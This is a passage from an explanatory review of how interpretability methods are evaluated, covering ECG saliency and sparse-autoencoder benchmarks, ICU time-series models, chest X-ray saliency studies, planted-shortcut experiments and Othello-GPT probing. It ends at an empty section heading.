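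In the published scores, the order of the methods on the synthetic data predicted their order on the ECGs fairly well. The rank correlation was 0.99 for the convolutional network, 0.77 for the recurrent network and 0.89 for the transformer. However, the researchers used the same score and the same types of network for both. KernelSHAP scored close to a random ranking on the ECGs for two of the three networks.

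The synthetic data also made it possible to compare faithfulness with agreement with an expert. Some signals had parts replaced with noise, which an expert who knew the design would ignore. For the recurrent network on one of these datasets, the gradient ranked first of six methods on agreement with this imagined expert but fifth on the deletion test, while Shapley Value Sampling ranked fifth on agreement and first on the deletion test. In this case, a researcher who chose the method with the most sensible-looking map would have picked one of the least faithful methods.

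The networks in this preprint had not seen damaged signals during training, so unfamiliar inputs may have affected the scores. Turbé and colleagues corrected this in the published version. They also replaced the gradient with another method and added a second dataset from a practical application alongside the ECGs.

These tests give three different answers because they judge explanations against different references: a whole beat, a single wave, and the network's own response to deletion. The deletion results deserve the most weight for finding out what a network uses, because only they come from intervening on the network. But they don't settle which method to choose, because Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients had almost equal deletion scores in the test by Suh and colleagues, and Turbé and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM.

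### Six ECG models and 450 autoencoders

Many researchers now start from a foundation model, a network trained on a large general dataset and reused for many tasks. If the model has learned a shortcut, every diagnostic tool built on it may inherit that shortcut, so it is useful to know what the model's activations contain. *ECG-InterpBench* (Duan, 2026) examined six such models with sparse autoencoders. The benchmark uses one fixed method to rank models, not interpretability methods, so a model's high score is no evidence that a sparse autoencoder is a better tool than, say, a probe.

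The test has five steps:

1. Pass the recordings in PTB-XL through a frozen model, meaning one whose weights no longer change, and record its activations at five depths. All six models have 768 activations at each depth.
2. Train autoencoders on these activations with five dictionary sizes, from 768 to 24,576 features. About 96 features are active for each recording on average, whatever the size of the dictionary.
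3. For each of 49 ECG measurements, such as heart rate or QRS width, find the feature that correlates most strongly with it in 4,096 training recordings.
4. Measure how strongly the same feature correlates with the measurement in recordings from other patients.
5. Repeat everything with three random seeds.

Six models, five depths, five sizes and three seeds make 450 autoencoders. Step 4 matters because the best of 24,576 features will look good partly by luck, and testing it on new patients reveals this.

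Duan reports several scores for each model. Reconstruction is the R² between the original activations and the autoencoder's version of them. Access is the average absolute value of the correlations in step 4. Coverage is the share of measurements with a correlation of at least 0.20.

HuBERT-ECG had the best reconstruction score, 0.985, but was fifth of six on access, with 0.272. ECG-JEPA led on access with 0.351. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a model's activations almost perfectly without giving a separate feature to anything a cardiologist would measure. Despite their high reconstruction score, HuBERT-ECG's autoencoders also had the largest share of dead features, meaning features that never became active, at 34% on average.

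The access scores are modest, since a correlation of 0.351 means that one feature accounts for about 12% of the variation in a measurement. But scores vary widely around the average. In ECG-JEPA, four of the 49 measurements reached 0.60 or more, and heart rate and QRS duration were among the easiest to find.

### Does the autoencoder help?

To put these scores in context, Duan compared several ways of predicting the measurements. Three of the six models illustrate the pattern, here with dictionaries of 6,144 features:

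| What predicts the measurement | CARDIAC-FM | ECG-JEPA | HuBERT-ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| All original activations together | 0.764 | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| All autoencoder features together | 0.677 | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| Best single original activation | 0.377 | 0.421 | 0.325 |
| Best single autoencoder feature | 0.320 | 0.342 | 0.265 |
| Best single feature from a random dictionary | 0.232 | 0.290 | 0.231 |

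The models contain much of the information, but it is spread over many features. Across all six models, the best trained feature beat the best feature from a random dictionary by only 0.034 to 0.088. The choice of model can matter more than training the autoencoder, since random features from ECG-JEPA scored 0.290, higher than the trained features from HuBERT-ECG.

The fourth row is stronger evidence against sparse autoencoders. The best original activation beat the best autoencoder feature in all six models, even though there were 6,144 features to choose from and only 768 activations. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate the properties that a single activation usually mixes, but someone looking for one number that tracks QRS width would often have done better with an original activation.

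Autoencoder features did better than original activations in a separate experiment on changing measurements. Duan trained probes to read the measurements, changed up to five features or activations to shift one probe's reading by a chosen amount, and recorded how far the probes for unrelated measurements moved. For ECG-JEPA, the unwanted movement was 1.44 times the intended shift with original activations and 0.69 times with autoencoder features. Autoencoder features caused less unwanted movement in all five models that qualified. However, only 5 to 15 of the 49 measurements per model passed the entry check, and the experiment measured effects on Duan's probes, not on a diagnosis. Autoencoder features may therefore be worse for reading a measurement but change it with fewer side effects.

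### The same models on a second set of patients

Duan then repeated the test with 100,000 recordings from 48,491 patients in MIMIC-IV-ECG, training 450 new autoencoders on the same six frozen models. This shows whether the order of the models stays the same when the patients and recording equipment change.

| Model | Reconstruction: PTB-XL | MIMIC | Access: PTB-XL | MIMIC | Coverage: PTB-XL | MIMIC |
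|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.272 | 0.279 | 0.663 | 0.610 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.972 | 0.985 | 0.351 | 0.324 | 0.772 | 0.781 |
| CSFM | 0.964 | 0.979 | 0.266 | 0.261 | 0.659 | 0.582 |
| ECG-FM | 0.940 | 0.955 | 0.331 | 0.282 | 0.788 | 0.625 |
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.936 | 0.958 | 0.331 | 0.295 | 0.806 | 0.674 |
| ST-MEM | 0.916 | 0.960 | 0.314 | 0.274 | 0.726 | 0.600 |

Spearman's formula turns these columns into rank correlations. On coverage, for example, the PTB-XL order is CARDIAC-FM, ECG-FM, ECG-JEPA, ST-MEM, HuBERT-ECG, CSFM. In MIMIC-IV-ECG, the same models rank 2, 3, 1, 5, 4 and 6. The squared differences are 1, 1, 4, 1, 1 and 0, which sum to 8, so:

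ρ = 1 − 6 × 8 / [6 × (36 − 1)] = 0.77

The squared differences also sum to 8 for reconstruction, which again gives a rank correlation of 0.77. For access they sum to 4, which gives 0.89. (Duan ranks ECG-FM just ahead of CARDIAC-FM on access in PTB-XL, though both scores round to 0.331.) Two unrelated rankings of six models would reach at least 0.77 about 5% of the time and at least 0.89 about 1.7% of the time. The rankings therefore carry over reasonably well, but six models are too few to estimate the agreement precisely.

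From PTB-XL to MIMIC-IV-ECG, the leaders on reconstruction and access stay the same, but the leader on coverage changes from CARDIAC-FM to ECG-JEPA. This change can't be attributed to the difference in patients, because the measurements also differed. Duan scored coverage and access with 49 measurements in PTB-XL but only seven in MIMIC-IV-ECG, such as heart rate, QRS duration and the height of the T wave. Each of the seven counts for 14 percentage points of coverage in any single autoencoder, so a model that represents them well could take the lead even if the patients were identical. Scoring PTB-XL again with the same seven measurements would separate the two explanations.

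The autoencoder's settings can also affect how the models rank. Duan ran a second version of the PTB-XL test in which the number of active features grew with the dictionary. The models' order on reconstruction hardly changed, but their order on coverage changed more. At one dictionary size, Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how similar two orders are, fell as low as 0.47 between the two versions. A change in which model leads on coverage is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between cohorts.

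Individual features were less stable than the ranking. Duan compared autoencoders trained on MIMIC-IV-ECG from different seeds by pairing their most similar features. The average similarity was only 0.29 to 0.38, depending on the model, where a score near 1 would mean the features were the same. The spaces that the features span together overlapped by 0.70 to 0.78. A feature that a researcher names "QRS width" in one training run may therefore have no close counterpart in the next.

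### A second study of the same model disagrees

In *CADENCE*, Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik (2026) trained autoencoders on CSFM, one of the six models in ECG-InterpBench, and found that single autoencoder features did better than single original activations, the opposite of the benchmark's result. They used 150,000 recordings from MIMIC-IV-ECG and a dictionary of 8,192 features. For 16 diagnoses, the best autoencoder feature in the last layer had an average AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the best original activation. In ECG-InterpBench, CSFM's best original activation scored 0.301 and its best autoencoder feature scored 0.266.

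The difference in reference answers doesn't explain this. CADENCE mostly uses diagnoses, which the researchers found by searching the ECG machine's automatic reports for keywords, while ECG-InterpBench uses measurements. But when Duan and colleagues tested their autoencoders on 49 measurements in PTB-XL, the autoencoder features still did better.

They also picked the best feature using the test recordings themselves, which favours the method with more candidates, but the advantage is probably small. If 570 of 15,000 recordings have the diagnosis, roughly the share with premature ventricular complexes, luck would lift the best of 8,192 useless features to an AUC of about 0.55 and the best of 768 to about 0.54. That difference of about 0.01 can explain little of a gap of 0.10.

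A more likely explanation is how each study summarises a recording. CSFM cuts an ECG into 1,200 pieces, each covering a tenth of a second in one lead. Duan and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the separate pieces and kept each feature's highest value in the recording, because an average would dilute a brief event such as an extra beat. ECG-InterpBench trains on one set of activations per recording, so a brief event may already be faint in the autoencoder's input. But the comparison in CADENCE may also be uneven. The researchers averaged the original activations over the recording when they trained probes on all of them together. If they also averaged single activations, some of the autoencoder's advantage comes from taking the maximum. Repeating the comparison with the maximum of the original activations would show how much.

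CADENCE also measures the effect of switching features off. For each of four targets, including left bundle branch block and the patient's age, the researchers trained a linear predictor on the model's activations. They then found the feature that contributed most to each predictor's output and gradually switched it off in 80 recordings. The output for left bundle branch block fell by 0.62 on the predictor's internal scale. Switching off a random feature of similar strength or a feature for atrial fibrillation had no effect.

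This experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. The autoencoder's decoder and the predictor are both linear, so removing a feature changes the output by exactly that feature's contribution. The researchers chose the feature with the largest contribution, so the output was certain to fall. They also chose the atrial fibrillation feature because it was unrelated to the predictor. The size of the fall does show that one feature can account for a noticeable part of a prediction. However, the predictor was added to CSFM and is not part of the model's own computation.

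Duan and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to describe features from the ECGs that activated them most. To check each description, they had the model use it to predict how strongly the feature would respond to other ECGs. Over 1,000 features, the median rank correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.65. This is a better check than asking experts, because nobody has to judge whether a description sounds medical. However, the researchers drew the 1,000 features from the 2,991, out of 8,192, that passed a filter. The filter excluded features that respond across many leads, because almost all the descriptions that failed in a pilot were of such features. The score may therefore not hold for the features the filter excluded.

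### Brain recordings and intensive-care records

Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to models of another medical signal, the EEG, in *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). According to Duan, they compared layers and dictionary sizes, looked for features with a clinical meaning, and tried to steer the models by changing features. They also related features to the frequencies in the signal, a reference that suits EEGs because doctors describe brain activity partly by its frequency. Their scores can't be compared directly with the ECG results because, as Duan warns, studies of autoencoders use measures that don't share a scale.

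Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, studied networks that use the first 48 hours of intensive-care records to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and stays longer than a week. The records cover more than 130 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results. Each feature in their autoencoder, TI-SAE, combines a few variables with one or more periods of time, so it can represent, for example, low blood pressure during the second night. A second component selects the features that matter for one patient's prediction.

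Unlike ECG-InterpBench, this study compares methods. Its deletion test replaces the most important readings with the patient's nearest other reading of the same variable, and a larger change in the prediction is better. A second score measures whether the highlighted readings are the ones that count as severe under SOFA, a standard score for organ failure. The study covers five networks:

| Network | Deletion: TI-SAE | Best other method | Severity AUC: TI-SAE | Best other method |
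|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete transformer | 0.086 | 0.063 | 0.593 | 0.578 |
| The same, pretrained | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.589 | 0.611 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 | 0.062 | 0.614 | 0.625 |
| BAT | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.588 | 0.608 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.536 | 0.621 |

TI-SAE ranks first on the deletion test for four of the five networks, but other methods rank first on severity for four of the five. The method of Ismail and colleagues, which scores moments and features separately, ranks first or second on deletion for every network. All the severity scores are close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing. This could mean that the maps are poor or that the networks rely on readings that SOFA doesn't count as severe. The severity score can't distinguish between these explanations.

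The deletion test also somewhat favours TI-SAE. Yeo and colleagues trained its selecting component to choose features that preserve the prediction when kept and weaken it when removed, which is close to what the test measures. Integrated Gradients has no such training. But such training doesn't guarantee success, since DynaMask, another method that learns which inputs to mask, did much worse.

The result on STraTS shows why interpretability methods need to be tested on several networks. TI-SAE needs activations that keep the variables separate, but STraTS blends the variables by averaging. A researcher who tested only on STraTS would have concluded that TI-SAE was less than a quarter as good as the best alternative, and one who tested only on HyMaTE would have concluded that it was far better than any other method.

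The researchers also applied an autoencoder trained on MIMIC-III, an older collection of intensive-care records, to later patients in MIMIC-IV without retraining it. Its deletion score fell only from 0.149 to 0.130, while the score for Integrated Gradients fell from 0.086 to 0.045. Both collections come from the same Boston hospital, so this tests the method on new patients but not at a hospital that measures and treats patients differently.

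Four clinicians rated 30 of the labels that a language model had written for TI-SAE's features, and gave them average plausibility scores between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. In a separate comparison, one language model turned each method's output into a written explanation and another judged the explanations. The judge preferred TI-SAE to Integrated Gradients for its use of clinical concepts in 33 of 50 cases, with two ties, and more of the clinicians' votes also went to TI-SAE. Without the labels, TI-SAE no longer clearly won. Much of the preference was therefore for the labels, so it is evidence that the explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful.

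## What have tests on chest X-rays and other medical images found?

Researchers can check whether a saliency map highlights the same area of a chest X-ray that a radiologist has outlined as diseased. The maps often don't match the outlines. It is harder to tell whether the attribution method is wrong or the network is using something other than the disease.

### From an outline to a score

Radiologists draw different outlines for the same disease, so researchers need a rule for combining them. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used lung scans that up to four radiologists had marked, and accepted a nodule (a small lump) if at least half of them agreed on it. For pancreatic tumours, it used outlines that a medical student drew and a radiologist corrected.

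Two scores compare a map with the finished outline:

- The hit rate is the share of cases in which the map's highest-scoring point falls inside the outline.
- The overlap score, or intersection over union, is the area that the outline and the highlighted region share, divided by the total area that they cover.

Suppose the outline covers 100 pixels and the map highlights 200, of which 60 lie inside the outline. Together they cover 100 + 200 − 60 = 240 pixels, so the overlap score is 60/240 = 0.25. If the map's highest-scoring pixel lies inside the outline, the map also counts as a hit. Unlike the hit rate, the overlap score depends on the cut-off the researcher sets for "highlighted".

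The overlap score and the hit score can disagree. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) shows a saliency map for fluid around the lung that has an overlap of only 0.078 but still counts as a hit.

Overlap is also limited by how much radiologists agree with each other. When Saporta and colleagues compared one group of radiologists with another, the highest average overlap for any finding was 0.720, for enlarged hearts. In *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities*, radiologists who drew boxes around the heart and lungs had an average overlap of about 0.92. Radiologists agree more on where the organs are than on where a disease ends. Both scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

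### A test at three sites

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) ran the largest recent test, reported in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital*. They trained two networks on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the image, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. The researchers then tested both networks on X-rays from other NIH patients, Stanford Hospital (the CheXpert collection) and two hospitals in Hanoi (VinDr-CXR).

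Separate radiologists also marked the most representative point for each of 520 findings at Stanford, which allows a comparison with people. The table gives the hit rates for Grad-CAM.

| Findings tested | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 520 that radiologists also located | 0.575 | 0.381 | 0.888 |
| NIH, all 191 | 0.487 | 0.188 | – |
| Stanford, all 827 | 0.541 | 0.368 | – |
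| Hanoi, all 1,243 | 0.327 | 0.224 | – |

The gap between DenseNet-121 and the radiologists is far too large to be due to chance, but the comparison is a little unfair. The radiologists knew which diseases were present when they marked them, while the network missed some, and a map can't be expected to locate a disease that the network didn't detect. When only the findings that DenseNet-121 detected at Stanford are counted, the hit rate rises from 0.541 to 0.687.

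For ViT-B/16, it fell from 0.368 to 0.151. Grad-CAM seems poorly suited to this transformer. The share of Grad-CAM's attribution that fell on the chest hardly correlated with the shares from LIME and SHAP, although those two methods agreed fairly well with each other. The low scores for ViT-B/16 are therefore weak evidence about what the transformer uses.

### What an average over findings hides

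DenseNet-121's hit rate was 0.964 for enlarged hearts in the NIH X-rays but 0.053 for thickening of the lung's lining in the Hanoi X-rays. ViT-B/16's map never peaked inside the radiologist's box for collapsed lungs in the NIH X-rays.

The high score for enlarged hearts is less impressive than it looks, because the heart is large and sits in much the same place on every frontal X-ray. A dot always placed over the lower middle of the chest would also score well, without using the network. A thickened lining often appears as a thin strip at the lung's edge, and DenseNet-121's map is too coarse to follow it. The map starts as a 10 by 10 grid stretched over an image 320 pixels wide, so each cell is 32 pixels across.

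An average therefore depends on the mix of diseases in a hospital's collection. Suppose a method has a hit rate of 0.9 for enlarged hearts and 0.1 for thickened linings at every hospital. Its average is 0.58 at a hospital where 60% of the findings are enlarged hearts and the rest are thickened linings, but 0.26 where only 20% are enlarged hearts. A different mix may explain some of the drop from Stanford to Hanoi, since the Hanoi collection labels thickened linings and the Stanford one doesn't. To separate this effect from a real drop in performance, researchers could compare only the findings that both collections label and give each finding equal weight.

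Results on mammograms vary similarly. *LENS*, a network that produces its own maps of suspicious areas, had a hit rate of 73.1% over 193 annotated mammograms. The rate was 87.5% for suspicious calcium deposits but 42.9% for architectural distortion, where the breast tissue is pulled out of shape. Only 14 mammograms showed a distortion, so the 42.9% rate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

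### Can a map warn of a wrong diagnosis?

Chapagai and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether maps reveal a network's errors at a new hospital. Such a warning would be useful because 47% to 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms, depending on the network and the site.

Nobody has outlined the disease on a new patient's X-ray, so the researchers used a measure that needs no outline. Software finds the chest in the image, and the measure, called enrichment, is:

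E = (share of the attribution inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

If the chest covers half of the image and contains 80% of the attribution, E is 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image has an E of 1. The researchers then measured how well E separates correct flags from false alarms, using AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For comparison, they did the same with the network's confidence, measured as the distance between its output and the threshold for flagging a disease.

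| Score used to detect errors | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| DenseNet-121, confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| ViT-B/16, enrichment | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| ViT-B/16, confidence | 0.660 | 0.656 | 0.681 |

Confidence did better than enrichment in every case. The researchers also built an error detector that combines confidence with how much the output changes when the X-ray is mirrored. They fitted it at NIH, with and without enrichment. The results rule out a gain of more than 0.011 in AUC from adding enrichment, for either network at any site.

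Adding enrichment made DenseNet-121's error detector worse by 0.023 on the Hanoi data. The detector had learned to treat concentrated maps as a sign of error because, in the NIH data, predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong after accounting for confidence, but in the Hanoi data such predictions were more often right.

The mix of diseases probably explains most of this reversal. When Chapagai and colleagues looked at one finding at a time, the median AUC for DenseNet-121's enrichment was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, so the maps were nearly useless at both. The pooled AUC in Hanoi was 0.618 largely because the network flagged different diseases there, with different error rates. A researcher who had tested only in Hanoi could have wrongly reported that the maps detect errors.

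One reason for the failure is visible in the mathematics. DenseNet-121 averages its last layer of features over the image and combines them into a score z for each disease, adding a constant b. If M is the map before Grad-CAM discards its negative values, and the map has H × W cells, then:

ΣM = H × W × (z − b)

The map therefore shows where the evidence for the score lies, but it doesn't help a reader judge whether the score is right. A confident false alarm comes from strong evidence, and that evidence usually lies inside the chest, as it does for a correct flag.

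Enrichment is also a coarse measure. A map that highlights the wrong lung scores as fully plausible, because all of its attribution falls inside the chest. The study therefore shows that this check fails, but a finer one might work. For LENS, the hit rate was 86.5% on correct predictions and 36.5% on incorrect ones, so the exact location seems to carry information about errors. However, a hospital couldn't use the hit rate to flag errors on new images, because calculating it requires a radiologist's box, which would make the warning unnecessary.

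Enrichment helped in one situation, when the researchers refitted the detector with labels from the new site. It improved the detection of missed diseases by 0.024 to 0.052 at Stanford for both networks and in Hanoi for DenseNet-121, but it didn't improve the detection of false alarms at any site.

### The benchmark behind the Stanford outlines

The Stanford outlines come from the earlier benchmark by Saporta and colleagues. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten findings, and three others drew a second set to show how well people do. Saporta and colleagues tested seven attribution methods on three types of convolutional network, averaging the outputs of 30 trained networks for each combination. In the main comparison, they included only X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the disease, so that a missed diagnosis wouldn't lower the attribution map's score.

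Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 generally did best, but averaged over the ten findings, its overlap was about a quarter lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where the hit rate was 66% lower. Grad-CAM had a higher overlap than the radiologists on two findings, one of which was consolidation, where fluid fills part of the lung.

A network's accuracy did not reliably predict the quality of its maps. The networks recognised tubes, pacemakers and other support devices with an AUC of 0.969, one of their best results, but the maps hit the device only 36% of the time. Maps did worse on findings that were small or had long, irregular shapes. Saporta and colleagues suggest this may be because Grad-CAM stretches a grid of only 14 by 14 cells over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide.

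Using 30 networks also increased overlap for all ten findings, compared with the best single network. Chapagai and colleagues used one trained network of each type, which may partly explain their lower scores.

Saporta and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual decisions. Researchers still use their outlines as a test. *MedicalPatchNet*, for example, uses them with both scores to compare a network's built-in explanations with those from Grad-CAM and two related methods.

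### Where radiologists look

Instead of asking radiologists to draw, researchers can record their eyes. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, used recordings of five radiologists reading the same 91 chest X-rays. They made the comparison in four steps:

1. Draw a soft round spot wherever a radiologist's gaze rested.
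2. Weight each spot by how long the gaze stayed there, and add the spots into a heatmap.
3. Average the heatmaps of four radiologists to get the reference.
4. Correlate the reference with a saliency map or with the fifth radiologist's heatmap.

In the first results, a plain outline of the lung region scored 0.637, slightly higher than the fifth radiologist's average correlation of 0.632 with the other four. This shows a problem with the score. Radiologists look mostly at the lungs, so any map that covers the lungs scores well, regardless of which parts of the image the network uses.

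The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the map's correlation with the average gaze over all the X-rays:

corrected score = correlation with gaze on this X-ray − correlation with average gaze

The lung outline's score then fell to −0.187. The fifth radiologist scored 0.028 and the best saliency map 0.029. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that maps can resemble a radiologist's gaze as closely as another radiologist's gaze does. That is true on this score, but the tie is weak evidence because both results are barely above zero. On a second corrected score, where 0.5 is random, the radiologist did better, with 0.558 against 0.529.

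Gaze is also a poor reference for explaining one diagnosis because, unlike an outline, it isn't tied to a single disease. Radiologists look at healthy areas to rule diseases out, and the saliency map that best matched their gaze gave equal weight to the maps for all 14 of the network's labels.

### Bad method or bad network?

Saporta and colleagues give three possible explanations for a map that misses the outline: the network may use a shortcut that the map correctly shows, the network may use the disease while the map is wrong, or both may be at fault. The hit rate is low in all three cases, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. A hospital could therefore discard a method that worked in the first case, or a good network in the second.

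Networks that read X-rays do use shortcuts, so the first explanation is a serious possibility. In 2019, Badgeley and colleagues reported that a network trained to detect hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. DeGrave and colleagues reported that networks for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on shortcuts rather than signs of the disease.

*Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (Wollek, Graf and colleagues, 2023) found a shortcut in a network that detects pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. On some X-rays, the saliency maps highlighted a chest tube instead of the collapsed lung. Doctors insert these tubes to treat pneumothorax, so a network that relies on them may miss patients who still need treatment. Checking whether the attribution falls inside the chest would not reveal this shortcut,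 because the tube is inside the chest too. Erasing the tubes from the X-rays and seeing whether the predictions change would give stronger evidence than the maps alone.

Wollek and colleagues also ran deletion tests to compare Grad-CAM with a method that combines a vision transformer's attention patterns across its layers. On one collection, when the patches ranked most important were removed first, the network's average confidence was 0.04 with the attention-based maps and 0.12 with Grad-CAM. Lower confidence means that a map better identified the patches the network relied on, so Grad-CAM was less faithful for this transformer. This supports the suspicion that its low hit rates on ViT-B/16 are partly due to Grad-CAM itself.

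Even the attention-based maps matched the outlines poorly. Averaged over many cut-offs, only about 16% of the area they highlighted lay inside the outline of the pneumothorax, compared with 11% for Grad-CAM. Because the attention-based maps did well on the deletion test, the mismatch suggests that the network was using something besides the collapsed lung. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the average includes low cut-offs, at which any map highlights too much.

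### Planting the shortcut

Researchers can remove the ambiguity by planting a shortcut and confirming that the network uses it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, which the network sorts by bone age, they pasted a hospital tag onto every training image of a child before puberty. In other versions, the shortcut was a striped pattern or a blurred background.

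They then measured whether each network relied on the shortcut. They took untagged X-rays that the network did not classify as "before puberty", added the tag, and scored the network by the fraction of predictions that changed to "before puberty". If the tag changed 180 of 200 predictions, the score would be 0.90. They called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85, and "normal" if it scored below 0.10 on all three shortcuts.

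Having both kinds of network lets the researchers tell a bad method from a bad network. A correct map should highlight the tag for the spurious network but not for the normal one. The table shows the structural similarity between the maps for tagged hand X-rays and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Identical images have a similarity of 1.

| Method | Spurious network (higher is better) | Normal network (lower is better) | Difference |
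|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.20 |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many noisy copies of the image.)

The methods highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they also highlighted it, only somewhat less, when the network didn't. A bright tag on a saliency map is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on the tag. For the dog photographs, the gradient maps of the normal network resembled the ideal map more closely (0.76) than those of the spurious network did (0.71). The difference column is the most informative because the ideal map is mostly blank, so any mostly blank map will resemble it to some degree.

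Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop separated the two networks about equally well, although Guided Backprop would have looked best in a test with only the spurious network. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

All of this assumes that the person checking the network knows what to look for. To imitate someone who doesn't, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps on X-rays without the tag. They concluded that the maps gave no sign of the shortcut, but their results are less clear. For three of the four methods, the two networks' maps had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which the researchers class as weak, so the maps did differ. But two normal networks might differ just as much, as the heartbeat networks trained from different random weights did. Comparing several normal networks with one another would show how large a difference should cause concern.

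A later paper, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), is more hopeful, stating in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It also compares explanations from networks with and without a shortcut, using a score designed to work for every type of explanation. This can show that the explanations contain information about the shortcut. But a good score doesn't guarantee that hospital staff would notice the shortcut, because a hospital with a single network has no shortcut-free copy to compare it with.

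Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For the spurious network, the median was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation, so people became more doubtful but didn't reject it. The median was 2 only in the group that had been told about possible shortcuts and saw results from TCAV, which tests for a named property. The participants weren't radiologists and the images weren't medical, so the result may not hold in a hospital.

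Someone who already suspects that a network relies on the tag can test for it without a saliency map, as the researchers did to sort their networks. Saliency maps would be most valuable for suggesting shortcuts that nobody had thought of, and the evidence for these methods is weakest there.

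## What do board games, proteins and language tasks offer as test-beds?

Most of the tests on heart recordings and X-rays compared a map of the input with an expert's idea of what matters. To test methods that read a network's internal activations, researchers need a different kind of reference answer, a fact that the network must track and that they can work out for every input. Board games provide one, because anyone with the list of moves can reconstruct the whole board. Proteins and language tasks provide weaker reference answers.

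### A language model that learned Othello

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small language model on Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can therefore change several squares, some far from the new disc.

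The model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and takes only lists of moves as input. Its vocabulary has a token for each of the 60 squares that players can fill, and each game is a sequence of these tokens. The input doesn't include the rules or the fact that C4 is next to B4. Li and colleagues trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games from a collection of about 140,000.

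After the model was trained on the random games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

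They then used probes to look for the board in the model's activations:

1. Run the model on part of a game and record its activations after one layer.
2. Work out from the moves whether each square is black, white or empty.
3. Train a probe to predict the state of each square from the activations.
4. Measure the probe's error rate on examples kept out of its training.
5. Repeat all of this with an untrained network.

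A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time on the trained model, only slightly less often than on the untrained one. But a small neural network used as a probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time after the seventh layer of the trained model, compared with 26.2% for the untrained one. A powerful probe might compute the board from traces of the moves, which even a random network preserves. Since the same probe did much worse on the untrained network, training must have made the board much easier to read.

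### Changing the represented board

To check whether the model uses the information that the probe found, Li and colleagues intervened on the activations. Suppose E6 holds a white disc and the researcher wants the model to treat it as black. The researcher adjusts the activations x at the latest move in small steps:

x′ = x − α × ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, and α is the step size. The researcher repeats the step until the probe reads E6 as black. The next layer partly restores the original disc, so the researcher makes the same adjustment there and in every later layer, then compares the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

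If N moves are legal, the score counts the illegal moves among the model's N most likely moves, plus the legal moves missing from them. Each illegal move displaces a legal one, so every mistake counts twice. Across 1,000 positions that can arise in play, the intervention reduced the average score from 2.68 to 0.12, or from 1.34 wrong moves per position to 0.06. Across 1,000 positions that can't arise in play, the average score fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Those positions couldn't have occurred in the training games, so the model probably works out legal moves from something like an internal board.

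This is strong evidence that the model uses the information the probe found, because an arbitrary change to the activations would probably not produce the right set of legal moves so often. But the best results required changes in five layers, and later layers tended to restore the original board. A method that changed only one layer could therefore fail even if it correctly located the information.

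Li and colleagues also used the intervention for attribution, changing each square in turn and measuring how much the probability of the predicted move fell. For the model trained on random games, the important squares were almost always the ones that made the move legal. For the model trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense because strong players consider the whole board.

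### Black and white, or mine and yours?

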